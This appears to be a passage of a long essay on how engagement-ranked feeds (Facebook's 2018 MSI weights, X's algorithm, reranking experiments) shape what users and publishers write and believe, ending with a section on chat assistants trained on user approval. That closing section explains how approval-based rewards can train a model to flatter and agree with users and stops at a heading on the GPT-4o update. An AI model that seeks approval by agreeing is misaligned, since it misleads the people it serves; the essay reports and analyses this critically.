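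Facebook also had a business reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives didn't necessarily conflict, since, as one employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

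### Points for likes, comments and reshares

Staff had just over a month to choose the weights, according to Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which is based on the documents. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was responding than about the type of response. Many put little value on having their posts reshared and saw resharing as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

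Staff also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual. From these they predicted how many extra posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected how much each kind of feedback led people to post more, so influencing users' behavior was part of the design from the start.

These were the main weights in the first half of 2018:

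| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without any added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. The document didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments, as Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz, so an insult could earn as many points as a thank-you note of the same length.

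Suppose a local party writes two posts about the town library. One thanks the volunteers who repaired the roof, and the other accuses the mayor of planning to close the building.

| | Thanking the volunteers | Accusing the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 × 1 = 100 | 30 × 1 = 30 |
| Reactions | 10 "love" × 5 = 50 | 40 "angry" × 5 = 200 |
| Significant comments | 4 × 30 = 120 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Reshares without text | 2 × 5 = 10 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
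| **Total** | **280** | **1,180** |

The accusation gets slightly fewer responses than the first post (110 against 116) but four times the points, mainly because people argue in full sentences. The closeness multipliers might not change the order. Even if the first post's responses all come from friends and count in full, while the accusation's all come from strangers, the accusation still scores higher, 354 to 280.

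For each user, Facebook's software estimated in advance how likely a post was to produce each kind of response, and it combined these estimates with thousands of other signals. A post that people were likely to argue about could therefore rise in the feed before anyone had argued about it.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

Facebook didn't publish the ranking weights, but anyone running a page could see how many comments and shares each post received. A publisher that posts many times a day has far more chances to infer a hidden rule than a borrower who occasionally applies for a loan.

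In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive material was doing best. He cited a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles about self-care and animals, meanwhile, had trouble getting noticed. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

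BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, because upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. The researcher nevertheless expected some publishers to "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing."

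Publishers found it difficult to leave Facebook. Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change had convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, based on interviews at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters, found that many were frustrated by frequent changes but still concentrated their social media work on Facebook.

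Political parties described a larger change in their conduct. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm." Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

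The parties made these complaints to Facebook and had their own interests to protect. They may have found it easier to blame an algorithm than to admit choosing a negative campaign, although a party that was only looking for excuses might not have volunteered the 80% figure. The claim about policy is the most serious and the hardest to check, because the published accounts name neither the parties nor the policies.

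Outside data from Poland show a clearer change in the reward for negative posts than in the parties' behavior. A Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an analysis by Dominik Batorski, whose firm studies social media. He found that negative posts became more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, seems to have turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere.

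British parties and their leaders also posted more attacks on Facebook in the 2019 election campaign than in 2017, according to *Unleash Britain's Potential (To Go Negative)* (Rossini, Southern and colleagues, 2023), which classified 3,560 of their posts. Attacks also drew more engagement. But the dispute over Brexit had become more bitter between the two campaigns, and the researchers expected more attacks for that reason.

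Rossini and colleagues also cite studies of the 2013 Austrian and 2014 Hungarian elections, in which negative Facebook posts got more comments and shares but not more likes. Voters therefore responded to attacks this way well before 2018. An objective that counts one substantial comment as much as 30 likes would favor negative posts even if voters' behavior hadn't changed.

Facebook could have learned more by experiment, but the usual experiments on readers wouldn't have been enough. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal survey of a 2018 ranking holdout, a group of users whom the company kept off a change to measure its effect. A holdout can show how a new ranking affects what readers see, but not how it affects what parties write, because a party writes the same post for readers inside and outside the holdout.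 The experiments around the 2020 election, described in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), also varied what readers saw.

### Local parties in the United States

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, followed the pages of local American parties from January 2016 to August 2021. Republican and Democratic pages had received similar levels of engagement for years, until the Republicans pulled ahead in the fall of 2018. Two of the researchers discussed the results with Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, which gives the number of times people shared each side's posts:

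| January to June | 2018 | 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Local Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

Democratic parties posted more often in this period, so the Republicans' lead didn't come from sheer volume.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, told NBC News that the suggested link to MSI was "implausible" because the change had reduced public content on the platform, including posts by parties. The company thought a divisive election cycle was a better explanation. However, the researchers found no similar rise for Republican groups on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. An election should have affected both sites, so this counts against Meta's explanation, though not decisively, because the sites have different users.

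The timing also fits poorly with the researchers' theory, since the break came months after Facebook announced the change. They acknowledge that they can't identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Their engagement counts don't show whether Republican parties changed what they wrote or the feed began to favor what they were already writing.

### How likes teach people to express outrage

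Likes and shares also give ordinary users a score for their posts. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied how Twitter users respond to that score. They trained software to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They then applied the software to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

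When a user's outraged tweets got twice as much feedback as usual, she expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day she tweeted. The estimate controls for her recent habits, her number of followers and the feedback on her other tweets. The increase is small, and weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. Because feedback was not assigned at random, the increase could also have another cause, such as a news story that angered both her and her followers for two days.

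The researchers therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. In the first, participants made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the experiment went on. This is good evidence that people can learn to express outrage from likes, but weaker evidence of how much they do so in daily life, where nobody has told them to maximize likes and they have to write the tweets themselves.

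Before choosing, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed network. If most of those tweets expressed outrage, participants tended to choose outrage the first time, before receiving any feedback, and later feedback affected them less. Feedback also affected real users less in politically extreme networks. Lowering the reward for outrage may therefore do little where outrage is already normal, although Brady and colleagues didn't test this.

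Brady and colleagues pointed out that a platform influences the feedback by deciding how many people see each post. MSI involved both kinds of learning, because it could bring an angry post more readers, and hence its writer more responses, while showing everyone else more examples of angry posts. They measured the expression of outrage, not the feeling, so people may have learned to sound angrier than they were.

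### The angry reaction goes from five points to zero

Facebook began counting each reaction emoji as five likes in 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). A staff member warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news.

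People could click "angry" on a post without wanting to see more like it. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more posts of that kind.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first revision | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| By October 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In July 2019, staff proposed lower weights for some reactions, but the company dropped the idea at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won when the company chose not to distinguish between emotions. In 2020, when the company was choosing between 0 and 0.5 points for anger, staff asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

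After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off.

That seems right for the angry reaction, but it doesn't show that Facebook could have lowered the other weights without losing anything. People clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied under 2% of the points from those three responses, before counting any comments. In the library example, the change in the last row of the table would cut the accusation from 1,180 points to 980 and the thank-you post from 280 to 250, if the other weights stayed the same. The accusation would still have almost four times as many points.

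The head of social media for Confederation, a far-right Polish party whose emotional posts did well on Facebook, hadn't noticed much of an impact when the Post interviewed him a year later.

### What kept the finding from changing the objective

Facebook revised MSI quickly when it hurt metrics the company already tracked. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India. By the end of September, Facebook had moved 11 countries to a strategy that allowed more video. By contrast, Facebook kept the extra weight on the angry reaction for more than a year after its own research linked the reaction to harmful posts.

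By Facebook's usual measures, MSI was a success. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the site each day. Many users said in surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had become worse, but that didn't outweigh the gains.

The clearest case is the boost Facebook's ranking formula gave to posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Data scientists on the integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, found that reducing this boost limited the spread of false posts. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced it for civic and health content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

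Under that condition, staff could correct the objective only with changes that didn't lower the score on that same objective. A change that made people argue less would almost certainly reduce the number of comments, so a more effective change was less likely to be approved. To approve one, Zuckerberg would have had to accept that some of the lost interactions weren't worth having.

Facebook also feared appearing partisan. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe an August 2019 post about a plan to favor higher-quality news. According to the post, Facebook had abandoned the plan because of "perceived anti-conservative bias." But the company had earlier denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party. Some employees had more principled doubts. One was uncomfortable judging legal parties by their ideology,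 and another noted that anger may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

These doubts are reasonable, because nobody had authorized Facebook to decide how angry politics should be. But keeping the angry reaction at five points also favored some kinds of politics over others. It looked neutral mainly because staff had chosen the number while trying to solve a different problem.

A former integrity worker interviewed in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* said that many of the leaked posts were off-the-cuff remarks by people who had no part in the decisions, and that the missing names made it hard to tell which posts to trust. Stepanov's memo is stronger evidence than most because she led the work and had presented the proposal, but it is still one person's account of a meeting.

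Facebook's public replies mostly addressed a broader accusation. A spokesperson denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and noted that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. Zuckerberg called it illogical to think Facebook would promote anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Both points may be true even if MSI rewarded attacks. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed the issue more directly, saying that people will exploit any optimization in some ways and that the integrity team was there to deal with it.

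### Less politics in the feed

In 2021 Facebook began testing ways to show people less political content, partly by giving less weight to how likely they were to comment on or share it. Backstrom said the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The company thus accepted much of the criticism for political posts but kept using engagement to rank other posts.

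This retreat produced some of the best evidence that ranking affects what publishers write. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) compared major American newspapers' print headlines with their Facebook headlines for the same articles, before and after the company announced a wider reduction in political content on July 19, 2022. Shen scored each headline by how closely its phrases resembled the language of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

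Each extra point of partisan slant in a print headline was associated with a gap of 0.71 points between the print and Facebook versions in the three weeks before the announcement, and 0.41 points in the three weeks after. The average post lost about 27% of its views, but the share of viewers who responded didn't detectably change, which suggests that the newspapers were reacting to the ranking and not to a change in their readers' tastes. Shen found no such effect on dates when Facebook had announced nothing.

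Headlines that moved closer to their print versions did not necessarily become more moderate. In one of Shen's checks, articles with strongly partisan print headlines got relatively more partisan headlines on Facebook after the announcement. The emotional tone of headlines didn't change. The measure of slant is crude. It rates a *New York Times* headline about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly liberal and the print version, about "Dismantling the Care Act," as having no slant. The study is good evidence that editors adapt their headlines to the feed within weeks, but weaker evidence that the feed had made those headlines more extreme.

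News became less visible on Facebook between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Meta changed course again after the 2024 election, announcing in January 2025 that it would bring more political content back into people's feeds. The feed still ranks posts by predicting how each person will respond, but the leaked weights stop in 2020, so publishers and parties can't use them to work out how much a comment counts today.

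## What X's feed did to its readers' opinions and follows

A feed can affect readers' opinions and which accounts they follow, even if they never study its ranking the way publishers do. The best test so far took place on X, formerly Twitter, which in 2023 let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm to reorder those posts, leave some out and add others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation.

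### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 it surveyed them and randomly assigned each person to use one of the two feeds. Those who used their assigned feed and returned for a second survey about seven weeks later earned $2.50. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 46% were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

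About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed, so the study amounted to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had to switch to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed had to switch to the chronological one. The rest kept the feed they had.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
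|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

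(Republican issues were those that Republicans tend to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine.)

Switching the algorithm on raised every figure, although the increase for activists was not quite statistically significant. Switching it off made no significant difference to any of them. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than the other (affective polarization).

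Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labeled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
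| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm clearly favored popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm also favored conservative posts, but much less strongly, and liberal posts still outnumbered them by nearly two to one. News outlets' share fell by more than half, while activists and entertainers gained. In the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), Hodler called it "shocking" that the algorithm promotes simplistic statements by activists over high-quality journalism.

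Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion, though the sample is too small to be sure. The algorithm changed their feeds less than it changed Democrats' feeds, raising the conservative share of political posts from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats. The size of the increase therefore doesn't explain who changed their minds. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that conservative messages are more persuasive to people who already lean toward them.

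### How large the shift was

The researchers also combined the answers on each topic into a scale and measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely people's answers vary. Switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.08 standard deviations on the Trump investigations, 0.11 on policy priorities and 0.12 on the war in Ukraine. On a scale combining all these questions, the shift was 0.12.

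If 100 people stood in a row from most liberal to most conservative, and their views followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would move the person in the middle past about three others, and a shift of 0.12 past about five. The 95% confidence interval for the combined scale runs from 0.04 to 0.21, or about two to eight places. For every 18 people who had to switch the algorithm on, about one more called the Trump investigations unacceptable than would have otherwise.

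In Dolan (2026), *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, a co-author of the study, agrees that such effects are small by the usual conventions. But she points out that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

Much of the shift seems to happen early, so it would be a mistake to multiply the effect by the number of seven-week periods in those years. People who had just switched the algorithm on ended up with much the same views as those who had been using it all along. For example, 40.9% of the new users and 41.0% of the long-standing users held anti-Zelensky views. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, the long-standing users should have been far more conservative. People had chosen their original feeds themselves, however, so this comparison isn't randomized.

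A small average shift could still matter on a platform as large as X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra cites a survey in which about 21% of American adults said they used X, which would be more than 50 million people. She also stresses that the study found no mass conversion from one party to the other.

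### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. They collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who agreed to share their usernames. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. Switching it off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

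A user keeps following an account until she unfollows it, whichever tab she uses. Suppose she follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. The algorithm shows her posts from five activists who each post ten times a day, and she follows them. If she then returns to the chronological feed, 50 of its 150 daily posts, or a third, come from accounts she found through the algorithm.

The browser extension provides some evidence of this. At the end of the experiment, it recorded what people would have seen in the chronological feed, even if they had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic one. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The estimate is rough, because only 599 people in the whole study ran the extension during the second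 survey.

In the experiment, people who started using the algorithm changed their views, but people who had long used it didn't change theirs when they stopped. A lasting effect would plausibly explain both results, but no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a Nature Asia press summary, therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed."

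Another possibility is that the two sets of people react differently. People had to deliberately choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older and more likely to be white and to have a college degree. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, and the asymmetry remained. But they couldn't adjust for personality, and people who dislike having an algorithm choose their posts may respond unusually when they have to use one.

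Opinions might also last without reinforcement from the accounts people follow. Someone who has concluded that an investigation is unfair can go on thinking so without daily reminders. An experiment would help to separate these explanations if it asked some people to switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off, and removed the newly followed accounts for half of them. The null result is less likely to be due to a lack of data, since the group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other.

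This complicates the condition that steering users counts as governance only if leaving is hard. Users could leave X's algorithm with one click, so by that standard it hardly governed anyone. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, leaving doesn't undo the algorithm's earlier influence on which accounts they follow. A right to switch off a feed would then protect new users better than those who have used it for years.

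### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the most prominent experiments on feeds had found no effect on political attitudes. Meta ran them with academic researchers around the 2020 American election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and that the academics had the final say over what they published.

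An experiment from October to December 2020 covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented. Some saw posts in chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. Those on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil or hateful content. Their political knowledge did not change significantly, nor did their polarization on issues or in feelings toward the other party.

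Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. This reduced the political news they saw and left them knowing less about the news, but their opinions stayed the same. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes the other experiment, which cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including polarization and belief in false claims.

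AlgorithmWatch's *Social media algorithms are harmless, or are they?* cautioned that the research design behind these seemingly reassuring Facebook results had limitations, and the X experiment points to a large one. Meta's chronological-feed experiment took an algorithm away from people who already had it. Doing the same on X also had no effect on opinions, even though switching the algorithm on did have one. We would therefore expect the Meta result if Facebook's feed had influenced people years earlier and the influence had lasted.

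We would also expect the Meta result if Facebook's feed had never influenced anyone's politics. The X experiment makes that result less informative, but it provides no direct evidence that Facebook's algorithm changed opinions. The two platforms had different users, algorithms and owners. Gauthier and colleagues call for studies that switch the algorithm on elsewhere.

The two studies' results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Affective polarization was one of the main outcomes the Meta experiments measured, and on X it didn't change even when people switched the algorithm on. The effects in the X study were on views about current events, which are probably easier to shift than long-held feelings about the parties.

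Experiments in which people left Facebook fit the explanation about followed accounts, because leaving removes those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarization. In another, around the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced net support for Trump in self-reported votes, but the effect fell short of the significance threshold the researchers set in advance. People who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends and gain free time, so losing the accounts they followed may not explain these effects.

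A small effect from a single change is weak evidence that a company lacks performative power. The X experiment gives another reason for this, because it shows that the effect of a change can depend on what people have already experienced. Switching users from one feed to the other produced a shift, but switching users in the opposite direction did not. Like Facebook's holdouts, the X experiment did not measure any effect on what publishers and parties write.

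### What users say they want to see

A company might defend an algorithm that maximizes engagement by arguing that people engage with what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on Twitter in February 2023, five months before the X experiment began. Around that time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it.

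For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from the algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how it made her feel and whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. If 100 tweets were ranked by anger, an increase of that size would move the middle one past about 18 others. The chosen tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

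Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so some of the political posts that helped keep users there may have been ones they would rather not have seen.

Survey answers aren't a perfect guide to what people want either. Someone may say she dislikes political arguments because she thinks she should, but read them anyway. Still, the results make it hard to treat engagement as a neutral record of what people want, at least in politics.

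Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mostly because they included fewer tweets by the user's opponents and fewer attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A company that ranked posts by users' stated wishes instead of engagement might therefore give them a more pleasant feed with fewer opposing views.

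A small adjustment avoided much of this problem. Users could answer only "yes," "no" or "indifferent," so many tweets had the same score. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more tweets from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of them. A platform has millions of posts to choose from, so it might find more civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

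The comparison probably understates the algorithm's total effect. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed as a baseline for what people had chosen for themselves, but they note that an algorithm also influences whom people follow, and the X experiment suggests that it does. So some of the anger in the chronological feed could have come from accounts the algorithm had introduced.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

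None of these comparisons shows which posts cause a change, because an algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and left the rest of X's ranking alone. They did this without X's involvement, using a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and reordered it within seconds.

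A language model counted how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed, such as support for political violence, hostility to the other party or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as antidemocratic or hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people took part for ten days. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

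The results below are from an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024).

| Compared with a control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterwards, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
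| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-point gain in warmth with about three years of change in the American population. That comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The true effect could be almost nothing or twice as large. The symmetry between the two groups makes the result more convincing, and so does the finding that 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

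The effects on anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment. The researchers measured warmth toward the other party only the day after the treatment ended, so the effect on warmth may have faded too. This could help reconcile the result with the X experiment, in which seven weeks of the algorithm left affective polarization unchanged. The reranking was also more concentrated than X's algorithm, which brings in more activists but also more entertainment, and the entertainment could offset some of the irritation.

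The effect on engagement matters because a company is unlikely to adopt a change that drives users away. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent, likes or reshares, and conclude that any effect is probably small. That conclusion seems too confident for reshares. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and people who saw more of them reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. These differences could be due to chance. But if moving hostile posts down did cut resharing by more than a third, a company that maximizes engagement would probably object, as Facebook objected to further weakening its reshare boost.

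The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello, in comments to Science Media Centre Spain, praised the extension for letting researchers alter a feed without the platform's approval, which had seemed impossible. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, also emphasize that platforms rarely agree to such experiments.

If X adopted this ranking, it would still be steering its users' politics, by a standard that a group of academics had chosen. Many people would support demoting calls for violence, but opposition to bipartisan cooperation, another of the eight attitudes, is an ordinary political position, though the extension moved a post only if it expressed at least four of the eight. The participants had agreed to the experiment. Stanford University suggests that users might one day choose such rankings for themselves, which would answer Lazar's question about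 authority better than a decision by the company.

### Engagement or the owner's choice

An algorithm designed only to maximize engagement could have produced the feed's conservative tilt if conservative posts attracted more replies and likes in the summer of 2023. It is also natural to suspect that Elon Musk had the algorithm favor conservatives, since he had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began that year and endorsed Trump about a year later.

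Some evidence supports the engagement explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, also favored right-wing content. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention. He thinks the same kind of ranking could favor other political views in other countries, depending on the local media and who uses the platform.

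None of this rules out a deliberate choice by X's management, since the feed's current tilt may have a different cause from its earlier one. A test could compare conservative and liberal posts with equal predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something besides engagement would be responsible. The test would require X's internal predictions. Likes are a poor substitute because they depend partly on how many people the algorithm showed the post to.

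The right remedy depends on whether the feed's tilt comes from optimizing for engagement or from the owner. A tilt caused by engagement could persist under a new owner, while one caused by the owner might persist even if the feed were optimized less for engagement.

Most of the effects in the X experiment, however, are changes in survey answers rather than in behavior. The experiment also found that people kept using X more and followed more conservative accounts, though the evidence on follows comes from only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. The study didn't observe whether anyone voted, donated or argued with relatives differently. Since party identification didn't change, it would be rash to assume that people voted differently.

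Even a large effect on opinion would not by itself be normative power, because X's readers could keep using the site whatever they thought of Zelensky.

The experiment also tested the feed as it was in 2023, and X has had years to alter the algorithm since. Pixel Envy's *The Political Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm* objects to the study's title for this reason. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán made a similar point to Science Media Centre Spain, adding that the study covers only people who already used X regularly and can't show how the feed would affect a newcomer. An experiment on today's feed might find a stronger, weaker or opposite tilt. But if the explanation about follow lists is right, some of the accounts that people discovered through the 2023 algorithm are still in their feeds, whatever X promotes now.

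## Chat assistants trained on user approval

A feed selects other people's posts, but a chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes the answer itself, so its training affects every sentence a user reads. Part of that training rewards answers people like. People score the answers and the company adapts the model to them, which is the reverse of credit scoring, where people adapt to a company's scores. Any change in users' behavior comes later, when they act on what they have read.

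### From a rating to a reward

A company starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The company then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes answers to a prompt, software gives each one a numerical reward, and the company adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely.

Ratings help to determine the reward. Typically, a paid rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters can't read every answer the model writes during training, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common version assumes that

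$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that raters would choose A about 73% of the time. The engineers fit the rewards to the choices that raters actually made. They can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary users in much the same way, by predicting which answers will get a thumbs-up.

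Approval is an imperfect measure of help because people usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who asks whether to confront her sister can judge at once whether the advice sounds sensible, but she may not know for weeks whether it was good. Agreeing with her is an easy way to win her approval without helping her. If agreement earns higher rewards, training will produce more of it, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

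### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

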